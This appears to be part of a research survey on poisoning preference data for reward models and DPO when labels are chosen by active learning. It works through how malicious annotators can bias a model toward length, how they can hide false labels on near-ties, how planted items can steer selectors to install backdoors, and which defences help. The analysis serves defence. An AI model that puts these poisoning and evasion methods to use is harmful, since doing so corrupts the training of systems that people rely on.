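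The balance also takes time to develop. Greedy D-optimal design picks the pair with the largest a = σ(m)(1 − σ(m))xᵀH⁻¹x, where H is computed before the new label is added. Once added, the label has leverage a/(1 + a), so the rule always picks the pair whose new label will have the highest leverage. That leverage is 0.8 if a is 4, as it might be early on, and just under 0.05 if a is 0.05.

Random selection is also fragile at this stage, because there are few labels. With 50 features and 100 labels, the average leverage is 0.5 under any selection rule. But greedy D-optimal selection sends annotators the most influential pair available, while random selection usually sends a less influential one. If the model refits to all of its data, later labels dilute the effect of a false one. They can't under hard elimination, because it permanently discards every hypothesis that the labels so far seem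 to rule out.

The theory behind active selection often does not cover these early rounds. Zhao and Jun's confidence interval requires xᵀH⁻¹x to be below a threshold for every labelled pair, so no single label can have too much influence. With 10 features, 100 distinct pairs and a 5 per cent chance of failure, their formula gives a threshold of about 1/1,630. With d features and n labels, the average of xᵀH⁻¹x is at least 4d/n, so meeting the threshold would take more than 65,000 labels.

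### How ties can teach a preference for length

A false label on a near-tie can affect predictions for pairs with a clear winner if the pairs share a feature. Moya and colleagues analyse pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in something irrelevant, such as length. If honest annotators split evenly, the average gradient is (β/2)tanh(m/2)x. This is zero when the model predicts a tie, and otherwise it moves the predicted margin back towards zero. An attacker who always chooses the longer response changes this average by βx/2, whatever the model predicts. One such label has little effect, but each one raises the weight on length, so the effects of many labels add up.

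Suppose an attacker supplies 10 per cent of the labels on tied pairs in which one response is 100 words longer, and always picks the longer one. The longer response then wins 55 per cent of the time instead of 50, and the fitted margin settles at log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Collecting more labels with the same 10 per cent share does not increase the margin. But if the model's reward rises in proportion to length, a response that is 500 words longer receives a bonus of 1.0. That bonus reverses the model's ranking of any pair in which the shorter response would otherwise lead by less than 1, including pairs on which up to 73 per cent of honest annotators prefer the shorter response.

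The same attack is more effective on pairs that are not tied. Suppose the longer response is better in half the pairs and worse in the other half, always by a margin of 1, and the model has one weight for quality and one for length. If 10 per cent of the labels are malicious and always favour the longer response, the bonus for 100 words is 0.24. With margins of 3, the bonus is 0.66. The attacker changes half of the answers it replaces whether the pairs are tied or have either margin, but the curvature is greatest for ties, so the weight on length moves least. For this attack, a selector that sends only ties to annotators would give an amplification factor below 1 if the share of malicious labels and the differences in length stay the same.

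A selector that favours pairs with large differences in length could make each false label move the model further. In their log-linear experiments, Moya and colleagues selected the honestly labelled ties on which the model wrongly predicted the largest margins. A hundred of these corrected the model as much as about 300 random ties. Part of this gain comes from larger feature differences, which would also make false labels more powerful. Another part comes from the factor tanh(m/2) (where m is the predicted margin), which applies only to honest labels.

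Length is a convenient target for an attacker because annotators already tend to favour longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in its training data, so an attacker may only need to strengthen an existing tendency. An excessive preference for length is also hard to define. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports the view that length bias is not entirely spurious, because longer answers can contain more information, and observes that attempts to remove it often overcorrect.

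Random errors are much less harmful because they do not favour any one feature. If 30 per cent of all labels are reversed at random, a response that 95 per cent of annotators prefer still wins 68 per cent of the time, so it remains the preferred response by a smaller margin. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found this pattern in neural reward models, whose benchmark performance barely changed over a range of random error rates, although their confidence changed. On one dataset, 30 per cent noise reduced the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086. Robustness to random errors is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who keeps favouring the same feature.

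### Where the linear analysis stops holding

The formula H⁻¹x describes small changes and can fail for large ones, even in the 100-vote example. At 95 to 5, it predicts that each flip will lower the log-odds by 0.21, so about 14 flips should reverse the verdict. It actually takes 46, because the curvature grows as the vote gets closer, so each further flip has less effect. At 53 to 47, the curvature hardly changes, and the formula correctly predicts an exact tie after three flips.

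Neural networks add a further problem because their features change during training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows that, for DPO with any differentiable model, flipping a label still shifts the gradient by exactly β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Although this shift does not depend directly on the margin, it changes with the model's weights, so an attacker cannot compute it once and reuse it throughout training. The loss may also have many minima, so a zero gradient at the attacker's target no longer guarantees that training will end there. In RLHF, a corrupted reward model affects the language model only through a separate stage of reinforcement learning, which the formula does not describe.

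Even computing H⁻¹ is impractical for a large model. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 preference labels, 6.56 per cent of which they had flipped to favour longer responses. They trained only a small set of added weights, but the gradient for each label still had 42 million entries. They approximated H⁻¹ and compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers. Dorseuil and colleagues describe influence estimates for whole networks as fragile and restrict theirs to the last layer, where the model is linear in its features and the leverage formula applies.

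The ranking of pairs by influence seems to carry over to neural networks better than the exact predictions do. When Moya and colleagues moved from log-linear models to a small neural network, their theoretical guarantee no longer applied, but 500 ties chosen by estimated influence still corrected the network more than 1,500 random ties did. They also fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model to recommend hotels, using training data in which irrelevant details, such as a building's age, tended to go with better hotels. They tested it on data where that relationship was reversed. Its accuracy was 92.1 per cent with 500 ties chosen by predicted margin and 74.6 per cent with 500 random ties. These results support using influence to compare pairs in a neural network, but the tests used honest labels and controlled tasks, so they do not measure how much harm a false label would do.

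## Can a malicious label on a close pair be told from honest disagreement?

The amplification claim also requires that reviewers miss false labels on selected pairs. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from a single label on a near-tie, but can learn much more from a long record of one annotator's labels if they know what pattern to look for.

### How often honest annotators agree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged every pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref, which has four judgements on each of about 10,000 pairs, and on 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, which has three to five judgements on each of about 12,000. Both figures exclude pairs on which nobody saw more than a slight difference, so they miss much of the disagreement on near-ties.

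*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that, on average, 63 per cent of annotators sided with the majority in MultiPref, 74 per cent in HelpSteer2 and 84 per cent in a set of Reddit summaries. Small panels inflate this measure, since four people tossing coins would average 69 per cent. MultiPref's average is lower than that, probably because its annotators could also call a tie.

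Agreement drops as responses get closer in quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts ranked research reports written by six AI systems. Two experts agreed 73.1 per cent of the time when the reports came from the best and worst systems, but only 55.3 per cent when they came from the top two. Both figures count a tie against a non-tie as a disagreement. *ReFigBench* (2026) measures closeness by the difference between an automated judge's scores, which is comparable to a predicted margin. The judge and humans agreed about half the time when the scores differed by less than two points, and 87.0 per cent of the time when they differed by more than ten.

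People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs twice, three days apart. They chose the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better.

Published agreement rates can look far higher than annotators' raw agreement because developers discard disagreement. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected scores from −3 to 3, without a zero. The raw scores had a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three most similar scores for each pair and dropped pairs on which those three spanned more than two points. It rose to 0.878 when they also dropped the 22 per cent of pairs whose average rounded to zero. This last step removes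 many near-ties from training, including any that developers had paid people to label because an active selector chose them.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) filtered outliers in the same way and reached 0.890. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) then tested how well the other annotators' scores in that dataset predict a held-out one. When the others agreed on a direction, the held-out annotator sided with them 96.35 per cent of the time if their preference was weak and 100 per cent if it was stronger. The filter guarantees the second figure because it removes any pair whose scores span more than two points. If two annotators both score 2, for example, a third score below zero would exceed that span.

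### Weighing the evidence

A reviewer can divide the probability of an annotator's labels if the annotator is malicious by their probability if the annotator is honest. The result is the likelihood ratio, and the ratios for independent labels multiply.

If 95 per cent of honest people agree on each of three pairs, an honest annotator has a 0.05³ chance, or 1 in 8,000, of picking the unpopular response on all three. An attacker who always picks it is therefore 8,000 times as likely to cast those votes. On exact ties, an honest annotator votes in the attacker's direction half the time, so each such vote only doubles the odds that the annotator is an attacker, and ten in a row multiply them by about 1,000.

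An attacker who favors one side only 60 to 40 is much harder to catch. Each vote in the attacker's direction multiplies the odds by 1.2, and each vote the other way multiplies them by 0.8. The natural logarithm of the odds grows by an average of 0.020 per vote, so reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about 340 votes. The table gives the number of votes needed to reach those odds on other kinds of pair.

| Honest annotators who would pick the attacker's response | Attacker always picks it | Attacker picks it 10 percentage points more often than they do |
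|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | about 100 |
| 27% | 6 | about 290 |
| 50% | 10 | about 340 |

Closeness helps the attacker hide, but by a limited factor. In both columns, ties take three to four times as many votes as the clearest pairs. In the last column, the attacker changes one answer in ten however close the pair is, so it can change about 34 answers on ties before the odds reach 1,000 to 1, compared with about 10 on the clearest pairs.

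The probability of guilt depends on these odds and on how common malicious annotators are. If one annotator in a hundred is malicious, evidence of 1,000 to 1 leaves odds of guilt of only about 10 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows which way the attacker is pushing. A reviewer who doesn't know this might check 1,000 honest annotators for a bias towards or away from each of 50 features. That takes 100,000 tests, and about 100 of them would show ten matching votes out of ten by luck. To bring the expected number of false alarms down to 0.01, the reviewer would need 24 matching votes in a row, or about 800 votes from someone who votes in the suspected direction 60% of the time.

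A more basic difficulty is that honest annotators don't choose at random between close responses. Someone who likes detail may pick the longer response every time while a colleague who values brevity picks the shorter, and the pair is still a near-tie. An annotator who votes for the longer response ten times in a row is therefore probably not choosing at random, but may still be honest.

### Scoring annotators by agreement

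Reliability models measure how well each annotator agrees with the others, so they don't have to guess a direction. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied it to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Each annotator gets a table with the probability of answering A, B or tie for each of the three possible truths. The program estimates the truth for every pair from the labels and the current tables, re-estimates the tables from those truths, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. An annotator's reliability is their probability of answering correctly, averaged over the three possible truths.

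In MultiPref, mean reliability was 0.646, and most annotators below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs. The method also reclassified pairs as ties, raising the share of ties from 12 to 29 per cent, and Huang and colleagues left those pairs out of training.

Near-ties give such models little evidence. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each annotator a trust value α and set

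P(annotator prefers A) = σ(α × margin).

An honest annotator has a positive α, a careless one has an α near zero, and one who reverses every answer has a negative α. At a margin of zero, the formula gives 0.5 whatever α is, so the label carries no information about whether the annotator can be trusted. Telling α = 1 from α = −1 with odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 3 labels at a margin of 3 and about 1,400 at a margin of 0.1. The test for a known direction needs only ten votes on exact ties because it checks for a feature the chosen responses share, which doesn't require a consensus on which response is better.

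On ties, Dawid and Skene's tables can reveal an annotator who always answers B, but not one who always picks the longer response if that response appears as A and B equally often.

Colluding annotators can make honest annotators look less reliable when reliability is scored by agreement. Suppose five people label each near-tie, two of them always pick the attacker's response, and the three honest annotators are each equally likely to pick either response. The colluders lose the vote only when all three honest annotators oppose them, so they match the majority on 87.5 per cent of pairs, while each honest annotator matches it on 62.5 per cent. A simple reliability model that starts from these majority votes will give the colluders enough weight to outvote all three honest annotators in the next round. On pairs where 95 per cent of honest people oppose the attacker, the colluders would win only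 14 per cent of the votes.

The likelihood alone also cannot show which annotators are honest. Hosseini and colleagues show that reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted labels unchanged, so their method needs most annotators to be reliable. In their synthetic tests with a reliable majority, it recovered the right orientation about 99 per cent of the time.

### What honesty on clear pairs gains

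An attacker can avoid low agreement scores by lying only on near-ties. Suppose an annotator judges 1,000 pairs, of which 800 are clear and 200 are exact ties. An honest annotator matches the majority on 95 per cent of the clear pairs and about half of the ties, or about 86 per cent overall. An attacker who answers honestly on clear pairs but always picks the longer response on ties changes about 100 answers from what they would honestly have given. If length is unrelated to how the others vote, the attacker still gets the same score.

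The attacker may even gain influence. In a reliability model with two possible answers, a vote has weight log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the annotator's reliability. If the attacker labels clear pairs carefully enough to get a q of 0.9, its vote has a weight of 2.2. Two honest annotators, each with a q of 0.7, have a combined weight of 1.7, so the attacker outvotes them.

Active selection can let an attacker change more answers with this strategy. If the selector raises the number of ties from 200 to 800, the attacker changes about 400 answers and still matches honest colleagues' agreement scores, so malicious labels become harder to catch when developers rely on agreement. But the extra ties can make the labels easier to catch when developers test long individual records for a known bias. Against an attacker who leans 60 to 40, 200 ties give typical odds of about 56 to 1, and 800 give about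 10 million to 1.

Annotators with long records are easier to check, but each can also poison more of the dataset. Wu and colleagues cite a safety dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, of whom four could poison nearly 6 per cent. They recommend spreading the work over many people, but this shortens each person's record. HelpSteer3-Preference had more than 6,400 annotators and kept three labels per pair, which is about 19 labels per person. That is enough to notice an annotator who always follows a rule the reviewer knows, but far too few to notice a 60–40 lean.

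Filters that check individual labels have trouble too. Wu and colleagues tested a defence that trains a reward model, deletes the labels with the highest loss and trains again. None of the three defences they tried on safety data for a language model, including this one, significantly reduced the attack's success when 0.3 per cent of labels were flipped. Near-ties should be especially hard for a loss filter, because when the model predicts a tie, a false label has the same loss as an honest one.

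### Check questions, repeats and shared patterns

Developers can hide questions with clear answers in an annotator's work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models annotators as ranging from fully committed to labelling at random. Someone who labels at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten such questions right, but an attacker who labels clear pairs honestly will do as well as anyone else. The questions still limit that attacker, because false labels on clear pairs can move the model further, as in the earlier length example.

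A check aimed at a suspected motive can work on close pairs. If reviewers suspect that an annotator is promoting a brand of car, they can show that annotator a close pair, then show it again weeks later with the brand names swapped. An annotator who prefers one writing style should tend to choose that style again, while a promoter will choose whichever response favors the brand.

Repeating questions can also reveal that an annotator is following a fixed rule, even if nobody has guessed what the rule is. If honest annotators repeat a slight preference 59 per cent of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 13 matches in 13 repeats give odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a fixed rule. But the 59 per cent comes from only 29 comparisons, and an honest annotator with firm tastes would also repeat most answers. An attacker who expects repeats can add some randomness, but will then change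 fewer labels.

Comparing annotators with one another doesn't require a known direction either. Two colluders who follow the same rule agree on every near-tie they both label, while two unrelated honest annotators agree on about half. But MultiPref's 227 annotators form about 25,700 pairs, and if each pair shared ten near-ties, about 25 pairs would agree on all ten by chance. With 20 shared near-ties, the expected number falls to 0.02. Few datasets have that much overlap. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset designed for more overlap, with 2,582 prompts each annotated by at least ten people, but the median annotator completed only 26 conversations.

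### The cost of removing dissent

All these patterns can come from shared taste. Zhang and colleagues found that style, unclear prompts and similar factors influenced more than 75 per cent of the disagreements they analysed. Length was a factor in 38 per cent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses were a factor in 14 per cent and 24 per cent. In one pair, the two answers to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and someone could reasonably prefer either.

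Because most annotators are honest, even an accurate filter removes mostly honest people. If 1 per cent of annotators are malicious and a filter removes all of them along with 5 per cent of the honest ones, about five in six of the people removed are honest. The honest annotators it removes are also likely to hold minority views, so removing them shifts the model towards the majority. Some of those views concern safety. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed over whether a model should explain acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet.

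Giving suspicious labels less weight is less drastic than deleting them, but it does not settle whether a label is malicious or an honest disagreement. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates, for each comparison, the probability that the label reports the true preference. A genuine tie corresponds to a weight of one half, but other causes can also produce intermediate weights. The method also assumes that most comparisons are reliable, which is less likely to hold when the selector favours near-ties.

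Zhang and colleagues instead train reward models on every annotator's label to predict a spread of rewards for each response. These models were better than standard ones at telling pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs with high agreement. Training on every label keeps minority opinion in the data, along with any malicious labels that resemble it.

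## Can an attacker steer which pairs are asked about?

An attacker who can add items to the unlabelled pool may be able to get those items selected, whereas one who only labels has to wait for useful pairs to come up. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) described this problem for security classifiers in *Adversarial Active Learning*. People who want to evade such a classifier keep producing new content, so its developers constantly need new labels but cannot label everything. If they use active learning to choose what to label, it selects from a pool that the attackers help to fill. Miller and colleagues argued that active learning introduces new vulnerabilities and amplifies some existing ones.

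The main tests since then have used image and sound classifiers with honest annotators, so any extra harm comes from the examples the selector picks, not from false labels.

### Planted images

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, Müller and Böttinger (2021) attacked classifiers made of two networks. A fixed, public network turned each input into a list of features, and a small trainable network used those features to make a prediction. Müller and Böttinger altered 500 images so slightly that people would hardly notice, yet the public network gave all of them nearly the same features.

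The classifier started with 20 clean labelled images, and the selector used entropy to choose 500 more for labelling. Because the planted images showed different things, their true labels gave the classifier contradictory training examples. Its predictions for them stayed uncertain, so the selector kept choosing them. On STL10, a set of photographs, it picked all 500 planted images, while random selection would have picked 12.6 per cent of them. Accuracy fell from 86 to 35 per cent. In five other combinations of dataset and network, the selector picked 83 to 100 per cent of the planted items, and accuracy fell by 9 to 17 points.

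Some of this damage comes from wasted queries. In the worst case, every query went to a planted image, leaving the classifier with only its original 20 clean examples. With a slightly deeper network on the same photographs, the selector picked 86 per cent of the planted images, which left about 70 queries for ordinary ones, and accuracy fell only from 84 to 70 per cent.

Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021), in *Double-Cross Attacks*, aimed to install a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. Each planted image had to leave the classifier unsure, so that the selector would pick it, and still look ordinary, so that people would give it the label the attacker wanted. On ImageNet, a large image collection, the retrained classifier gave the attacker's label to over 90 per cent of images with the pattern, even though planted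 images made up less than 0.1 per cent of its training data. Average success was lower on two smaller datasets, at 68 and 48 per cent.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also tried their images on Amazon's SageMaker labelling service, using their own model as the victim. All the planted images met the service's default threshold for human labelling. The attack succeeded because the workers labelled accurately, giving 98.1 per cent of the planted images the label the attackers wanted and 99.1 per cent of the clean images the correct label.

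### More planted items or more harm from each?

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, included the random baseline needed to separate these two effects. They tuned backdoor images to make the classifier uncertain and planted them in a pool of distorted pictures. The classifier then selected 10 per cent of the pool for labelling over ten rounds. The table gives their results for two datasets. Success is the share of test images with the backdoor pattern that the classifier assigned to the attacker's class.

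| Selection rule | CIFAR-10, 0.5% planted: share of planted images selected | CIFAR-10: success | SVHN, 1% planted: share of planted images selected | SVHN: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6% | 16.4% | 11.0% | 84.4% |
| Smallest gap between the two likeliest classes | 35.5% | 30.0% | 23.6% | 90.6% |
| Highest entropy | 89.4% | 43.7% | 86.2% | 94.0% |
| Lowest confidence in the likeliest class | 95.8% | 48.2% | 88.6% | 94.1% |

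The headline success rate of 94 per cent comes from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. It is weak evidence about active selection because the same attack reached 84 per cent under random selection. The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, are better evidence. Entropy selection picked 89 per cent of the planted images in the first round, so they filled about 45 per cent of that batch despite making up only 0.5 per cent of the pool.

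Failed attacks in these experiments scored about 10 per cent, as expected with ten classes. Above that baseline, the CIFAR-10 attack scored 38.2 points under the lowest-confidence rule and 6.4 under random selection, a roughly sixfold difference. The rule strengthened the attack by picking 11 times as many planted images, although each one that received a label did only about half as much harm on average. Diminishing returns explain at least part of this drop, since success reached only 46 per cent when Zhi and colleagues forced every planted image into the first round.

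The share of the pool that the budget covers limits this kind of amplification. If the budget covers 10 per cent of the pool, random selection picks each planted item with a probability of 10 per cent. Steering can at best make selection certain, so it can multiply the expected number of planted items selected by at most ten. Preference pools are often much larger relative to the budget. A thousand recordings produce 499,500 pairs, so with a budget of 1,000 labels the limit is about 500.

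Attackers may fall far short of that limit without detailed knowledge of the selector. Zhi and colleagues had access to the classifier's weights. When they tested the planted images on models with other architectures or random starting weights, the images were selected, and the attack succeeded, only about as often as under random selection. Müller and Böttinger needed to know only the public feature network. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues did not need the weights either, but they sent the classifier up to about 520,000 queries while preparing their images.

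Altered images are a less reliable way to plant a backdoor if the attacker hasn't tuned them to be selected. Mendez (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, found that backdoors worked better when the attacker altered images after selection, because the selector often didn't pick images altered beforehand. Among the selected images, the backdoor worked best in those the classifier was most certain about, which counts against the assumption that the most uncertain items are always the most useful to an attacker.

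### Who supplies the pairs?

The prompt and the responses in a pair may come from different sources. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*'s pipeline, developers supply a fixed set of prompts, and for each one the selector chooses two responses from 30 outside models. The selector therefore determines which models' responses the annotator sees, but not which prompts. If one of the 30 models were malicious, a random pair would include its response 6.7 per cent of the time (2 in 30). A selector that always chose that model would show its responses 15 times as often.

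In a consumer chatbot, users write the prompts and the developer's model writes the responses. An attacker can still often get the response they want with a suitable prompt, without access to the model or its training data. When Hillel and colleagues tried their coin-flip prompt on GPT-5, 43 per cent of its answers contained the false statement.

Developers can also write the prompts themselves and sample the responses from their own model. An outsider then cannot directly plant a pair, but a malicious annotator can still influence the model through labels.

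### What would a planted pair need?

Whether an attacker can steer the queries depends on the selection rule. Entropy sampling gives a high score to any pair of similar responses, but near-duplicates would do little more than waste the budget. A pair would do more damage if its responses differed in the feature the attacker cares about but the model still scored them about equally.

Rules based on confidence widths favour pairs unlike those already labelled, such as prompts in a rare language or on an obscure subject. An attacker could find such pairs without knowing the model's weights, but copies of the same pair soon score low. Under the D-optimal rule, a pair with score *a* has a score of *a*/(1 + *na*) after *n* identical pairs have been labelled, if its predicted margin stays the same. A score of 4 falls to 0.8 after one label and to about 0.1 after ten. Under an entropy rule, every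 copy keeps the maximum score of one bit if the labels split evenly, because the predicted margin stays near zero. The attack by Müller and Böttinger relied on contradictory labels that keep entropy high in this way, so a width-based rule should resist it better, though they tested only entropy.

An attacker without access to the ensemble could score high on information gain only by guessing where its members disagree, and that disagreement should fade once honest labels arrive. BAL-PM's bonus for unusual prompts would help an attacker who submits them, but only at first.

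Rules that seek large gaps, such as DeltaUCB, have a different weakness. Under these rules, a very bad response has a good chance of being paired with a strong one. Honest annotators will then reject the bad response, which helps an attacker only if that response also contains something the attacker wants the model to avoid. The model might learn to penalise that feature as well as the poor quality.

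This last case is the closest to the image attacks, because the annotators tell the truth and the damage comes from a misleading association. Checks on annotators' honesty would not detect the attack. The developer's best protection is to have other pairs in which the same feature appears in good responses, since honest labels on those pairs would weaken the association.

### Why control of both is worse

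In log-linear DPO, reversing a label shifts the gradient in proportion to x, the difference between the two responses' features. An attacker who controls only the label can choose the sign of this shift but has to accept whatever x the selector provides. Controlling only the pair lets the attacker choose x, but they then have to predict what honest annotators will say. An attacker who controls both can set the direction of the shift and, within limits, its size.

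*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses this powerful attacker, who adds whole pairs with their labels to an existing dataset. It assumes the attacker knows the full environment and can find a response that produces almost any desired feature difference. Even so, the attacker may need to add many pairs, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*.

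Hillel and colleagues found that attacks were more effective when the attacker had more control over the training examples. They trained a model on 2,000 examples, of which 10 per cent promoted false claims about invented creatures. Before training, the model chose the false claim on 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions. An attacker who controlled the prompt and the vote raised this to 51 per cent, or to 65 per cent by including the target question in the prompt. An attacker who also controlled the response directly raised it to 97 per cent.

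The difference was larger when the model wrote its own answer. Full control produced the false claim in 93 per cent of answers, while the user-level attack had no effect at that scale. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were malicious, the user-level attack reached 16 per cent. It was much better at promoting an insecure coding habit, which appeared in 60 per cent of the model's solutions with 200 malicious examples. Most of these tests used upvotes and downvotes on single responses. With DPO, the effect on multiple-choice answers was much smaller, at about 11 per cent.

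These are the closest tests on preference data, but they put every malicious example into training instead of using an active selector. In a test with fake financial news, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of false answers from 34 to 73 per cent. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, so a selector could matter if an attacker can steer it to pick more of them. No one has tested whether a selector would favour such examples over ordinary user feedback.

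Whether an attacker can control both which pairs are asked about and how they are labelled also depends on who judges the planted pairs. Suppose an attacker plants 500 pairs, the selector picks all of them, and the attacker runs 1 per cent of the annotation accounts. If the platform assigns pairs at random, the attacker labels about five of them. If users judge the responses to their own prompts, as they do in many chatbots, the attacker labels all 500.

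Chatbot Arena users write the prompt and vote, but the site picks the two models at random, so an attacker who wants to vote on a particular model has to wait for it to appear. In simulations for *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), moving the top model down to second place took 557 votes and, because of this wait, about 35,000 interactions. A selector that the attacker could steer towards that model would remove most of the wait. But *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that attackers do far better by voting on other pairs too, since every vote affects the shared ranking. Random pairing therefore offers less protection than the number of interactions suggests.

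### From images to text

One technical condition of the image attacks does hold in preference learning. *ActiveUltraFeedback* and BAL-PM both estimate uncertainty with small networks on top of a frozen language model. If that model is public, an attacker can compute a planted response's features in advance, much as Müller and Böttinger did for images.

Producing the right text is harder than producing the right image, because an attacker can change thousands of pixels by tiny amounts but must change text a word or character at a time, and annotators may notice odd wording. In a linear model, a feature that appears equally in both responses also cancels out of the margin. A hidden pattern would have to appear in only one response, or interact with the prompt in a way a linear model doesn't capture. The selector's scores are also usually internal, so an ordinary user could not query them hundreds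 of thousands of times, the way Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues queried their classifier.

An attacker could therefore plausibly steer a preference selector towards a broad type of pair, such as questions in a neglected language. Controlling exactly which pairs it selects would require much more knowledge of the model. The success rates from image classifiers cannot be used to estimate how often either kind of steering would work.

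### Limiting what one source can add

Developers can limit exposure by capping how many selected pairs come from any one source. Suppose an attacker supplies 500 of the 100,000 pairs in a pool and the budget is 1,000 labels. Random selection would pick about five of the attacker's pairs, while a selector that the attacker steers perfectly would pick all 500, or half the budget. With a cap of ten pairs per account, the attacker would need 50 accounts to get all 500 selected.

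The cap's effectiveness depends on the checks on new accounts. Chatbot Arena already had rate limits, bot protection and detection of malicious users, and its developers worked with the researchers to add login requirements and a test for automated users. These measures make it more expensive to create many fake accounts, but they do not stop someone who pays real people to take part.

A cap should also apply across rounds, because one that resets with every batch would let an attacker continue indefinitely at a slower pace. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that 256 planted images in each of two training rounds worked better than 512 in one.

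Provenance records, which show where each prompt and response came from, make other defences possible. Developers can restrict the most sensitive training to trusted sources, send each pair to annotators who have no connection with its supplier, and remove everything from a source that later proves malicious. They can also compare how often the selector picks pairs from different sources. If it picks 1 per cent of the whole pool but 80 per cent of one account's pairs, that account is worth investigating.

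An honest contributor can also have a high selection rate. Someone who contributes the only medical questions in a minority language should have one, because the model knows little about those questions. A strict cap would discard many of this expert's most useful pairs. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues identified the same problem with filters that remove unusual images, which are often the images active learning needs. Developers may therefore need to verify honest experts and give them a higher limit.

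Other defences make the selector harder to predict or deceive. Zhi and colleagues suggest combining or randomising selection rules. Miller, Hu and colleagues tested a mixed strategy against an attacker in *Adversarial Learning* (2017). Müller and Böttinger found that training the feature network along with the rest of the classifier completely stopped their attack from working. But this training needs many labels, so it cannot protect the early rounds, when planted items can take up most of the labelling budget.

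## Can early false labels misdirect later queries?

An attacker who cannot add pairs to the pool may still influence which pairs annotators see, because each label changes the model and the model's scores determine the next queries. Suppose a few early labels falsely favour long responses, so the refitted model predicts that longer responses will win by a large margin. Honest labels on pairs in which the shorter response is clearly better would expose the error. But a rule that selects predicted ties skips those pairs, so the error can persist even if every later annotator is honest.

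### One lie in a binary search

The effect is easiest to see in a search for a single number. Suppose the amount of accuracy that people will give up for politeness is a threshold between 0 and 1, and each pair of responses tests one value. Annotators choose the polite response if the threshold is above that value and the accurate one if it is below. A binary search tests the middle of the remaining range and discards the half that the answer rules out. Dasgupta explains in *Two faces of active learning* that this can find a threshold with about 20 labels where random labelling needs a million.

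Let the true threshold be 0.3, and let the first annotator lie.

| Value tested | Honest answer | Answer given | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below | above | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | below | below | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | below | below | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | below | below | 0.5 to 0.5625 |

After ten honest answers, the range runs from 0.5 to about 0.5005, and the search never tests a value below 0.5 again. Rechecking all eleven answers does not reveal the false one, because a threshold just above 0.5 agrees with every answer, while the true threshold contradicts one. The only warning is that all ten honest answers are "below", which would happen in only one search in 1,024 if the threshold were placed at random between 0.5 and 1.

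Suppose the developers instead collect labels at 100 random values, and one label is false. About 20 of the values lie between 0.3 and 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would contradict about 20 honest labels. The threshold that contradicts the fewest labels therefore stays close to 0.3. A false label right beside the threshold can move it past one or two neighbouring values, typically a shift of 0.01 to 0.02. Most of the 100 labels would be redundant if everyone were honest, but they protect the estimate when a label is false.

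### How RobustCAL discards hypotheses

Real labels are noisy, so a sensible algorithm would not discard half of the possibilities after one answer. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, studied a more cautious algorithm called RobustCAL. It starts with a finite set of hypotheses, each of which gives a yes-or-no answer for every item. With preference data, an item would be a pair, and the answer would say whether the first response is better. Items arrive one at a time:

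1. If the remaining hypotheses disagree about an item, the algorithm buys its label and records which hypotheses got it wrong. If they all agree, it buys nothing, since the label could not change their ranking.
2. At checkpoints, such as each time the number of items doubles, the algorithm finds the hypothesis with the lowest recorded error rate.
3. It permanently discards every hypothesis whose error rate is higher than this by more than a threshold.

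Chen and colleagues set the threshold at

√(2βρ/t) + 3β/(2t) + ρ/2,

where t is the number of items so far, ρ is the share of items on which the two hypotheses disagree, and β grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. The first two terms allow for chance and shrink as t grows. Chen and colleagues added the last term to allow for corruption.

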